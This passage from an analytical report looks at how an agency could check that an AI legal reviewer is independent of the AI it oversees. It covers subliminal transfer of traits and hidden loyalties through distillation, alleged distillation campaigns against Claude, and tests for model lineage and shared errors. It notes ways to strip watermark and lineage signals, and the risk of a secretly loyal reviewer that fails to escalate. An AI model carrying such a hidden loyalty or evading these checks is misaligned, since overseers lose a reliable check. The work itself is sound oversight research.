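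*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also found the effect without LoRA, in a small model, Pythia-160M. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found it in several open models. The second study used LoRA throughout, so it does not answer the criticism, but it complicates testing a reviewer. In 75% of its tests, the trait that rose most in the student was not the teacher's. A teacher that loved emerald, for example, could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. A loyalty to the minister might likewise appear in the reviewer as favour towards the minister's party, and a test that mentioned only the minister could miss it.

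It is less settled whether a different base model blocks the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang and colleagues found transfer between models with different starting weights, data and designs, but it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student trained on neutral numbers, and their typical gain was 35 percentage points. Between the Pythia and OLMo families, 14% did, and the typical gain was 2.5 points.

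Tang and colleagues also trained student models on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, instead of on its finished text. The advantage of a different base then largely disappeared, and a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A company can easily train this way with its own models or open-weight ones, but a rival's paid service rarely provides all of these probabilities.

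*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) gives a more practical warning. The researchers told a Qwen model to identify as GPT, removed every mention of the name from its output, and trained a Gemma model on 100,000 examples of the filtered output. When asked what it was, the Gemma model ranked "GPT" first.

Most of these studies concern simple traits, such as a favourite animal, and nobody knows how readily something as complicated as a conditional loyalty would pass in this way. A different base model usually weakens the transfer, so the evidence supports requiring one, but it doesn't support relying on that difference if the reviewer learned from the serving AI's outputs.

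### Distillation between companies

Ordinary distillation can make two models alike even without hidden signals, because the student learns the teacher's mistakes along with its correct answers. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer repeats its teacher's verdict on half of all legal questions and judges the other half independently, missing 10% of the unlawful orders among them. If its teacher is the serving AI, it will pass 55 of every 100 unlawful orders that the serving AI missed. A fully independent reviewer with the same 10% miss rate would pass 10. The distilled reviewer might still score better on a general test, because copying a strong teacher usually improves a weaker model.

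Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions, so an inexpensive reviewer from the serving AI's developer may well have been distilled from the serving AI. Distillation between rivals is harder to detect. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities this way, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

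| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against set criteria, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

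Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

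The post includes no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. Anthropic also has a stake in the accusation, since it competes with all three and uses the episode to argue for limits on advanced chip exports to China. The details make the accusation credible, but outsiders cannot check the account records.

Even if every figure is right, the post does not measure how similar the resulting models are to Claude. It doesn't give the share of the exchanges that the companies used in training or the amount of other material they mixed in. The companies mostly sought abilities in coding and tool use, and Anthropic does not mention law. A model could learn from Claude how to work through a long task and learn benefits law elsewhere.

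The DeepSeek campaign, though the smallest, may be the most relevant to a reviewer. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so that the scores could be used to train another model. A model trained this way learns to give answers that Claude would score highly. If it then reviewed a Claude-based serving AI, it might favor the same arguments, even if it had never copied any of Claude's legal work.

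Harvey's Tenet shows how hard it can be for a buyer to find out what a reviewer learned from. Suppose the agency's serving AI runs on Claude. Tenet comes from a different company, with a different base model and its own legal training, so it would appear to meet a strict training requirement. But its base model, Kimi K3, came from Moonshot, and Anthropic does not say in its post whether any of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges went into that model. Harvey may not know either. Unless Moonshot discloses its training data, or a test for distillation gives a clear result, the agency cannot tell whether its reviewer learned partly from Claude.

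## A reviewer from a different jurisdiction

Harvey is an American company, but it built Tenet on a base model from Moonshot, a Chinese company. If the agency's serving AI is also American, Tenet may or may not count as coming from a "different jurisdiction," because the phrase could mean at least four things.

| Possible meaning | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| The state that can command the developer | Which government can make the developer alter the model |
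| The place where the model runs | Which authorities can read the files, seize the machines or cut off the service |
| The law that the training data favours | Which country's rules the model falls back on when nobody tells it which to apply |
| The law that the model has to apply | Which verdict is correct |

These can point to different countries. The benefits agency could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers and ask it to apply the agency's statute, and the model might have learned more American law than any other kind. If a rule required only a reviewer "from a different jurisdiction", the agency and its suppliers could choose whichever meaning suited them.

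Both models have to apply the agency's own law, so training data that favours another country's law is usually a handicap. Where the model runs matters mainly for secrecy and for keeping the service available. The useful difference is therefore which jurisdiction has power over the developer.

The rule must also specify which government it guards against. Suppose the agency's country has no leading developer and the serving AI is American. A rule requiring the two models to come from different countries would reject a reviewer from a second American company, even though the agency's minister has no authority over either company. It would accept a reviewer from a small domestic firm, which the minister could threaten more easily than any other. The agency needs at least one model from a developer outside the country to protect itself against its own minister, and two developers that are not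 both under the US government's authority to protect itself against that government.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The main argument for a foreign reviewer is that a government can pressure companies within its reach. It can threaten their contracts, licences and other customers, and it can do this to two domestic developers almost as easily as to one.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

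On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" his department, and gave it three days to agree. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

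The government argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company wanted an "operational veto" and could disable or alter its model during a war. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military faces real uncertainty if a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system.

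Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract. Once the department was running a model, Anthropic could not monitor its use, change it or shut it down. The company also said the government was punishing it for its public views.

Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each statute, and the courts reached opposite results. On March 26 the California court issued a preliminary injunction blocking the government's measures while the case continued. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the two rulings left Anthropic excluded from Defense Department contracts but free to work with other agencies.

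The California court gave its full ruling on August 27, mostly in Anthropic's favour. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. By then the department had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models.

On September 25 the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems for now. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the broader statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's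 Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it.

The dispute was about two Anthropic restrictions that went beyond the law, not about legal review. A legal reviewer would stop only unlawful orders, so a department that wants "all lawful uses" could in principle accept one. In practice it would probably object, because somebody has to decide what is lawful, and a reviewer that can block an order has the kind of veto that Hegseth and Michael complained about.

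The strongest support for a foreign reviewer comes from the dissent in Washington. Judge Karen Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. A second American developer would face the same choice, so requiring only a different company does little to reduce this pressure. A foreign developer has less to lose, unless it has staff, data centres or many customers in the United States.

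But the case also shows a weakness in the argument. Anthropic is a domestic company, and it still refused and won an injunction in a domestic court. A foreign company might not have been able to win one. The California court noted that Congress wrote the narrower statute with hostile foreign actors in mind, and that such actors generally lack due process rights. A foreign reviewer would therefore be harder for a government to command but easier for it to dismiss. A law that requires a foreign reviewer should also say what happens after a dismissal. For instance, it could require every order to go to a human lawyer until a replacement is running.

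### Whether foreign models judge differently

A foreign reviewer would be worth more if it also brought different judgment. On moral questions, the evidence is that it mostly doesn't.

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. In one, respondents rate how well statements about loyalty, equality, authority and similar values describe them. In the other, they judge whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are ever justifiable. The researchers ran each survey 20 times per model in English and in Chinese, then compared the answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people.

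All twenty models answered more like the Americans than like the Chinese. On the first survey, the developer's country made no detectable difference to this tilt. On the second, Chinese models tilted slightly less, but this difference was only a tenth the size of the tilt. Questioning the models in Chinese, or telling them that they were Chinese, reduced the tilt only a little. The first survey distinguishes poorly between the two nationalities, though, because the average Chinese person's answers to it were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of other Chinese people.

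Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found the same thing with Swiss politics. He gave 66 models from five countries a questionnaire for parliamentary candidates and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members. The developer's country did not predict a model's position. By his measure, leading models from different families agreed 92.3% of the time, compared with 88.6% for politicians within a single party.

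Barmettler also gave nine leading models the official information booklets for 48 real referendums and asked them to vote. He excluded one model from the analysis because it nearly always refused. The models differed far more here, matching the popular result between 60% and 98% of the time. Grok voted no on 94% of the proposals and the French model Mistral on 83%, regardless of which side of politics the proposals came from. A model's answers to the questionnaire did not predict its votes. This is a reason not to read too much into surveys of values, including Haslett and colleagues', since a legal reviewer has to decide concrete cases. But the votes don't support using nationality as a guide, because the two models most inclined to vote no come from different countries.

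Buyl and colleagues reach a different conclusion in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*. They had models describe thousands of political figures and measured how favourable each description was. According to Barmettler's summary, Chinese models favour centralised government and Western models favour liberal democracy.

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the questions differ. A model's view of divorce may come mostly from internet text, much of which is the same for every developer. But a government may care enough about a model's view of a dissident or a head of state to regulate it. Haslett and colleagues note that China requires its developers to build socialist values into their models, a requirement it imposes openly, by published rule.

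Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. They put 2,303 Chinese-language questions to 20 models and checked whether the answers complied with China's content rules. Chinese models did better on average than foreign ones in all six categories. The gap was widest on the Chinese constitution and "socialist core values", and small on commercial matters.

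Individual models again varied more than the national averages suggest. Claude 4.5 complied 98.3% of the time and the Chinese model Qwen3 98.0%, but Yi-34B, also Chinese, complied only 73.2% of the time. The gap between the averages widened when Cui and colleagues tried to stop the models from complying by giving them a dangerous persona and telling them not to refuse. Average compliance fell from 97% to 91% for the Chinese models they tested and from 89% to 61% for the others.

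These scores measure obedience to content rules, and a model can score high by refusing to answer, so they are weak evidence of how well a model would judge whether someone else's order is lawful. They do suggest where a foreign origin might matter. Whether fourteen days' notice is required is much closer to commercial law than to ideology, so a foreign reviewer would probably read that rule as a domestic one does. The two might disagree if the agency stopped payments to people who had joined a banned protest. That disagreement would help only if the foreign model were less deferential than the domestic one. A developer whose own government requires respect for state authority could easily supply a more deferential model.

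### Competence in somebody else's law

A foreign reviewer still has to apply the agency's law. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this by asking them about the same facts under Chinese, Californian and German law. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract's validity may depend on whether a guardian ratifies it. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany, it may need a legal representative's consent or later approval.

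In the easiest task, the model gets the name of one jurisdiction and must give the right conclusion. In the hardest, it gets a pool of conclusions and must match each jurisdiction to its conclusion. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Developer's country | Chinese law | Californian law | German law | All three matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | US | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 43.7 |
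| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 98.7 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | 94.8 | 97.4 | 96.1 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | China | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 71.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 98.7 | 100.0 | 94.8 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 96.1 | 85.7 | 72.7 | 30.4 |

The best models have almost no advantage on the law of their home jurisdiction. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on Chinese law, and Qwen3.7-Max made none on Californian law. German law is foreign to all seven models, and the three Chinese models did worst on it, though for two of them the difference is a few questions. The home advantage is much clearer in small models. Qwen3-8B, which an agency could run cheaply on its own machines, got 94.8% of the Chinese questions right but only 57.1% of the German ones.

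The near-perfect scores overstate performance because of how the questions were selected. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an earlier DeepSeek model all gave the same answer and cited acceptable sources. Legal professionals then checked the remaining questions. Requiring the models to agree removed the questions on which leading models disagree, which would be the most useful to an agency assessing a second reviewer.

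Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every question correctly on the easy task, where it was told which law applied, but on the matching task it matched all three conclusions to their jurisdictions only 40.5% of the time. A reviewer of benefits orders would normally know which country's law to apply, so its work is closer to the easy task. But it could still recall a foreign rule correctly and attribute it to the wrong country. Checking its citations would not reliably reveal this error, because the models' citations were often wrong or incomplete even when their answers were right. On the easy task, no model in the table scored above 68 out of 100 for its citations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.

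In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave four American and three Chinese models 60 short prompts that named no country, in English and in Chinese, on subjects such as unemployment insurance. They labelled by hand which country each of the 2,520 answers assumed. When instructed to give a single answer, the models assumed American institutions in 74.5% of answers to English prompts and Chinese institutions in 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts. All seven models showed the same tendency, so the language of the prompt mattered more than the developer's nationality.

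This is a serious risk for an agency that works in English outside the United States. If the file refers only to "the statute", both the serving AI and the reviewer might assume American ideas about notice, and a reviewer made in Beijing could make the same mistake as one made in San Francisco. Wang and Suresh's prompts were deliberately bare, but a real file would contain many clues about the country. The remedy also takes little effort. The agency should name the governing law in the reviewer's instructions and attach the current text, whoever made the reviewer.

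### Influence, secrecy and sovereignty

Most governments' first objection to a foreign reviewer would be that it gives another state influence over their decisions. The developer's government might make the developer train a secret loyalty into the model, and a model that can block orders could then hold up the ones that government dislikes. This seems far-fetched for housing payments, since few foreign governments care who gets them, but it is a strong reason not to use a foreign reviewer for sanctions, border control or arms exports.

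Secrecy is a more ordinary problem. The order on the 4,000 recipients comes with files on their addresses and finances, and if the reviewer runs on servers abroad, the authorities there may be able to demand them. An agency could not send classified orders abroad at all.

The sovereignty objection would remain even if the foreign developer were honest and discreet. Parliament and the courts answer to the country's citizens in some way, and a foreign company doesn't. When Hegseth attacked Anthropic, he objected to "unelected tech executives" having a say over the military, even though those executives were American.

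Running an open-weight foreign model on government machines resolves most of the secrecy concerns, because the files never leave the agency. The developer also can't change the model or switch it off. However, any loyalty that the developer trained in before publishing the weights remains. The minister's own technicians could also retrain the model, which would remove the protection its foreign origin offers, so a court or an independent auditor should run it. The agency also can't keep one version for ever. The Washington court made a similar point about Claude when it said that the Pentagon could not use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Each new version gives the developer's government another chance to interfere.

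Using a model from an allied country reduces the danger of sabotage, because an allied government has less reason to disrupt the agency's work. That government may also have a data-protection agreement with the agency's country. But the alliance also weakens the reviewer's independence, because the closer the two governments are, the more readily one might pressure its own developer as a favour to the other.

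The most useful concession is to let the foreign reviewer escalate concerns to a domestic lawyer but not block action. This answers the complaint about sovereignty, because the domestic lawyer makes the final decision, and it limits any obstruction by the reviewer to delay. The lawyer must not work for the minister, who would otherwise control that decision. The foreign reviewer should also supplement a domestic reviewer, not replace it, because a disloyal model could do damage by failing to escalate a problem.

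A foreign open-weight model seems defensible as a reviewer for the benefits agency if a tribunal runs it and the model's only power is to escalate. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones, so many governments would have to choose between a model they distrust and a weaker one. The case for a foreign reviewer is much weaker for a defence ministry, even though pressure from above may be greatest there.

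### Foreign judges in Hong Kong

Some courts already ask foreigners to judge a government's acts under domestic law. In Hong Kong, Article 82 of the Basic Law, the territory's constitutional document, lets the Court of Final Appeal invite judges from other common law jurisdictions. Five judges usually hear an appeal, often including one from overseas. The overseas judges have mostly been eminent jurists from Britain, Australia and Canada. They swear the local oath and apply Hong Kong law, so their foreign origin affects only whether their careers and reputations depend on the local government.

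Hong Kong's arrangement for overseas judges has some of the safeguards that a foreign AI reviewer would need. An overseas judge has one vote in five, and can persuade colleagues but not overrule them. The political authorities can also limit the effect of the court's rulings. In January 1999, Sir Anthony Mason, a former Chief Justice of Australia, joined a unanimous ruling that many mainland-born children of Hong Kong residents had a right to live in the territory. Five months later, the standing committee of China's legislature issued its own interpretation of the Basic Law, which narrowed that right for future cases.

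A foreign judge may reach the same verdict as local judges. In August 2024, Lord Neuberger, a former president of the UK Supreme Court, joined a unanimous decision to uphold the convictions of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai and other democracy campaigners for an unauthorised march in 2019. Critics said that he was lending his name to repression. Defenders of the overseas judges answer that a judge who applies local law honestly will sometimes have to uphold a law he would not have written. A foreign AI reviewer would raise the same difficulty, because its approval could make a harsh but lawful order look fairer than it is, and officials might advertise the approval for that purpose.

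Unlike a model, the judges could resign. In March 2022, Lord Reed and Lord Hodge, the two most senior judges of the UK Supreme Court, resigned from the Hong Kong court. Lord Reed said that they could not stay without appearing to endorse an administration that had departed from the values of political freedom and freedom of expression. Lord Sumption resigned in 2024 and wrote in the *Financial Times* that the rule of law in Hong Kong was in grave danger. These resignations gave the public information that no single judgment had. A model's developer could withdraw it, but may prefer to keep the contract. The nearest substitute would be for the tribunal to publish, with personal details removed, every order that the foreign reviewer had escalated and the agency had issued anyway.

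## How independence could be verified

A company register usually shows a developer's country and owners, but no comparable register exists for training. If the benefits agency considers Tenet as its reviewer, it can easily learn that Harvey built the model on Kimi K3. It is harder to learn whether Kimi K3 was trained on the serving AI's outputs, or whether the two models misread the same notice rules. What the agency can find out depends on whether it can get the company's records, the models' weights, permission to send queries, or a set of cases with known answers.

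### Asking the developer

The agency can start by asking the reviewer's developer to list the base model, the sources of training data, the contractors who supplied examples and every model whose outputs it used. These records can cover data, distillation and specifications together, which is more than any test can cover, but they are also the easiest evidence to falsify.

In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out that model cards, the fact sheets that accompany published models, are reliable only if the distributor is honest, since a company that renames somebody else's model can also rewrite its card. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, can prove that two files are identical, but it doesn't help once anyone has changed even one weight. A developer can also log the training run for outsiders to check later, but nobody can create such a log for a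 model that was released without one.

Developers can also make honest mistakes in their records. The developers of the Pythia research models trained some versions on a full text collection and others on the same collection with duplicates removed. According to its documentation, Pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the collection without duplicates, but Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found very strong statistical evidence that it had learned from the full collection. Researchers had commonly used this model to study how training works.

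The serving AI developer's logs can also show who collected large numbers of answers, as Anthropic's did in the 2026 distillation campaigns, but not what the collectors did with them.

### Comparing weights

A verifier who has both models' weights can test whether one model descends from the other, or both from a common ancestor. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a hypothesis test. It assumes that the two models began from separate random weights, then measures how unlikely their similarity would be if that were true.

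The method relies on the arbitrary order of a network's hidden units, the small computing elements inside each layer. Shuffling the units along with their connections does not change the model's answers. If two models began separately, the seventh unit in one is no more likely to resemble the seventh unit in the other than any other unit there. But if one model descends from the other, the units stay in the same order, so those in matching positions resemble each other.

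The verifier measures how similar the two models are, shuffles the units of one, and measures again. After 99 shuffles there are 100 results, and for unrelated models the unshuffled result has a 1% chance of being the highest. A faster version pairs each unit with its closest match in the other model and checks whether the pairs follow the original order. It then combines the evidence from all layers.

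Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture, and the tests detected all 69 related pairs. With the faster version, the probability of such a result by chance was too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One of the detected descendants, Llemma, had gone through further training equal to 37.5% of the original Llama 2 training. With results this extreme, a verifier could set a threshold strict enough to make false accusations extremely rare.

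A dishonest company can defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units after copying a model. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for a common type of layer in which each unit has two sets of incoming weights. Anyone who reorders the units has to reorder both sets in the same way. The verifier matches the two models' units once with each set and checks whether the matchings agree. The test also works on models with different architectures, and it still detected that models were related after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It has no mathematically guaranteed error rate, though it behaved as if it had one on the 141 unrelated pairs.

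Thakur and Khoury's lineage signatures avoid the matching step. Most language models consist of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the signal passing through it. For each block, the verifier multiplies the incoming and outgoing weight matrices. The product contains a multiple of the identity matrix. Even separately trained models share this component, so the verifier subtracts it and compares the remainder between the two models. The average similarity is the lineage score, which is near 1 for closely related models and near 0 for unrelated ones. A pair counts as related if it scores higher than every pair known to be independent.

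Among small language models with about 30 million weights, true descendants scored at least 0.855 and all other models scored at most 0.004. Among public models, the chat version of Llama 2 scored 0.995 against its base. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336, and seven independently trained models scored within 0.001 of zero. A legal model with heavy additional training might therefore score well below 1 and still be easy to recognise as a descendant.

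Shuffling or rescaling the hidden units doesn't change this score. Thakur and Khoury also tried to remove the signal through training, in a small network that was not a language model. Bringing the score down to the threshold lowered performance by about 1.5%, and pushing it reliably below the threshold lowered performance by 12%. A company with something to hide might accept the smaller loss. The method needs both sets of weights and two models with the same depth and width, and it can't show which model came first.

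Both methods count a distilled model as independent of its teacher. Zhu and colleagues define independence by the random starting weights alone, so two models qualify even if they were trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Thakur and Khoury class a distilled student as unrelated even if it imitates its teacher perfectly, and the students in their language-model test scored about 0.002. These results are correct for what the tests measure, but they would badly mislead an agency that took "independent" in its everyday sense. If the serving AI ran on Claude, Tenet would pass a weight test even if Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on nothing but Claude's answers.

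### Querying the model about its training order

Companies rarely give outsiders the weights of their best models. Kuditipudi and colleagues can test whether one model was derived from another with only query access to the first and a record of the order of the second model's training data.

Models tend to assign slightly higher probability to text from later in their training than to text from earlier. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model's probabilities can match the order only by chance. The verifier takes passages from the serving AI's training data and measures the probability the reviewer assigns to each one. If the later passages tend to be more probable, the reviewer probably descends from the serving AI. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, so the verifier corrects for this with a third model known to be unrelated.

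The researchers tested more than 40 models adapted from the Pythia and OLMo series. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would have had at most about a one in 100 million chance of producing so strong a result. The correlations were tiny, often far below 0.1, so the test needs many queries. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that each test would use 64 million tokens (words or parts of words) and cost about $179 at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. A government agency could easily afford that. If a service returns only text, the verifier can estimate the probabilities from the model's answers.

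Further training weakens the signal but doesn't easily remove it. One OLMo model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the period the record covers, and the test still worked with 256 million tokens of queries. The three weakest results among the Pythia models came from small models that later training had made much worse at predicting text in general.

The serving AI's developer could hand over a false training order, which would make any reviewer look unrelated. The verifier can guard against this by running the test on the serving AI first, since a genuine record should correlate with the model it produced. Getting the record is harder, because developers may refuse over copyright claims or competition. The adapted models in the experiment had all inherited weights, so finding no correlation would be poor evidence that the reviewer was not distilled from the serving AI.

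Comparing two models' answers is an unreliable way to establish whether one descends from the other. On one measure of matching output, Kuditipudi and colleagues found a similarity of 0.80 between two separately trained Pythia models, but only 0.77 between one of them and its own adapted version.

### Looking for a teacher

Distillation is harder to detect because the student model learns the teacher's behaviour without copying its weights. In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) present a method that uses the student's weights and query access to possible teachers. It generates inputs suited to the student, then looks for the teacher whose outputs best match the student's. They tested it only on models that classify or generate images, so their results do not yet show whether it works on legal reviewers.

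*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests language models for distillation. The method needs an earlier version of the suspect model, ideally from before the suspected distillation. The verifier collects answers from several possible teachers and measures how much better the newer version predicts each teacher's answers than the older version does. The teacher for which this improvement is largest is the most likely source.

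When the true teacher was on the list of candidates, the method identified it for all 19 students that the researchers had distilled themselves, and for seven public models trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. But the agency doesn't know whether there was a teacher at all, so the verifier has to choose how large an improvement counts as distillation. In the controlled experiments, this yes-or-no judgment was right 83% of the time when the researchers had set the threshold using other students of the same teacher, and 61% of the time when they had not used that teacher. Guessing would have scored 50%. When they also removed that teacher from the list, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

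The method's success also depends on how much of the teacher's output the verifier can see. When the researchers used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method did not identify the right teacher for any of the seven public models. Many commercial models hide or summarise their reasoning, so the verifier would probably need help from the serving AI's developer.

A developer can prepare for this by watermarking its model's text, so that the word choices carry a faint statistical pattern set by a secret key. A student model trained on enough of that text picks up a trace of the pattern. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this trace in the answers of a suspected student. The test works out how training on those answers would change the weights of a small separate model, then compares that change with the changes that the teacher's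 text would cause under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. If the suspect had not learned from the watermarked text, the real key would have a one in 1,000 chance of being the best match.

Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 distilled models for each watermark setting, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. They detected 79% of the models when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. An earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

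Whether the trace remains detectable after further training depends on the kind of training. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, left every model detectable at a looser false-alarm rate of 5%. Further training on ordinary, unwatermarked examples nearly erased the trace from the models' answers. At the strict rate, the test then caught at most 3% of these models, compared with at least 80% of similar models without the extra training. The trace was still in the weights, and a verifier with both the weights and the original distillation examples could usually find it. A company might nearly erase the trace from a distilled model's answers unintentionally, for example by training the model on a collection of statutes.

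The verifier also has to ask about the right subject. Chang and colleagues distilled some models on one collection of mathematics problems. At the easiest watermark setting, the test detected 96% of these models with other questions from that collection, but only 56% and 3% with questions from two other mathematics collections. It detected none with questions about code or general conversation. If a company had used the serving AI's answers only to improve its model's coding, legal questions would probably not reveal it. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks text only from Claude models released since August 2026. The exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot took place earlier, so this test could not show whether they were used to train Kimi K3.

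A positive result is much more informative than a negative one. Suppose that 30% of the reviewers on the market learned from the serving AI, and that the test catches 45% of these with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. A reviewer that tests positive is then more than 99% likely to have learned from the serving AI. One that tests negative is still 19% likely to have done so, and the chance stays close to 30% if the reviewer's developer trained it further on ordinary examples.

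### Counting shared mistakes

The agency can also measure whether the models make the same mistakes, regardless of their history. This requires only query access and a set of orders whose legality is undisputed.

Suppose lawyers write 400 plainly unlawful orders, and the serving AI and the reviewer judge each one separately. If each model misses 40 and they miss the same 14, false agreement is 3.5%, and the false-agreement formula gives an error correlation of 0.28. The agency should care most that the reviewer would pass 14 of the 40 unlawful orders the serving AI had accepted, or 35%. The verifier should then repeat the test with the serving AI's drafts and reasons attached, since the reviewer will see these in practice. The verifier also needs a set of lawful orders to detect a reviewer that blocks too many of them.

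The main weakness is the small number of misses. With only 40, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 50%. If the earlier estimates are right, the share is 42% for a typical reviewer from the same model family and 33% for one from another family, so the range is too wide to tell them apart. To narrow it to five percentage points either way, the verifier would need about 350 misses, or some 3,500 unlawful orders. If the models missed only 2% of unlawful orders, the verifier would need about 17,500 orders. Choosing harder orders would produce more misses, but the result would then describe hard orders rather than the agency's usual work.

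A developer that obtained the test orders could train its model on them, so the verifier has to keep them secret and replace them regularly. The result applies only to the two model versions tested, and an update to either model could change it.

### Finding contradictions without an answer key

Much of the expense comes from having lawyers determine the right answers. A check from Gorbett and colleagues avoids this. The verifier writes pairs of statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "this order complies with the notice rule" and "this order breaches the notice rule". Each model classifies the two statements separately as true or false. If a model labels both true, the verifier can tell that it has made a mistake without knowing the law. If both models label both statements true, they must have accepted the same false statement.

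In the paper's example, two models judge 100 such pairs. Both accept the false statement in 10 pairs, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true statement. The verifier can see these 6 contradictions and certify that false agreement is at least 6%. In the other 4, both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. The verifier can't tell these 4 errors from correct agreement, because the answers would look the same if the accepted statement were true. Gorbett and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a higher minimum from the same answers without assumptions about which statements are true.

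The check can therefore miss false agreement between consistent models. Suppose that a developer trains both models never to contradict themselves but teaches them no law. They must now choose one statement from each of the 6 contradictory pairs. If both always choose the false one, false agreement remains at 10%, but the certified minimum falls from 6% to zero, so the models would seem to have improved. The best commercial models probably contradict themselves less than the open-weight models in the study, so the check would tend to reveal least about the models that an agency would most want to use.

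In the experiments, the check certified between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset, after a correction for their tendency to answer yes. A high count is therefore a good reason to reject a pair of models, but a low count is not a reason to accept one.

Legal statements also need careful drafting, because two that look like opposites can both be false. If a statute leaves the method of notice open, for example, a model would be right to reject both "the agency must give notice by post" and "the agency must not give notice by post". On a contested question, such as whether a message to an unopened account counts as notice, perhaps neither statement is clearly true, and then the guarantee fails.

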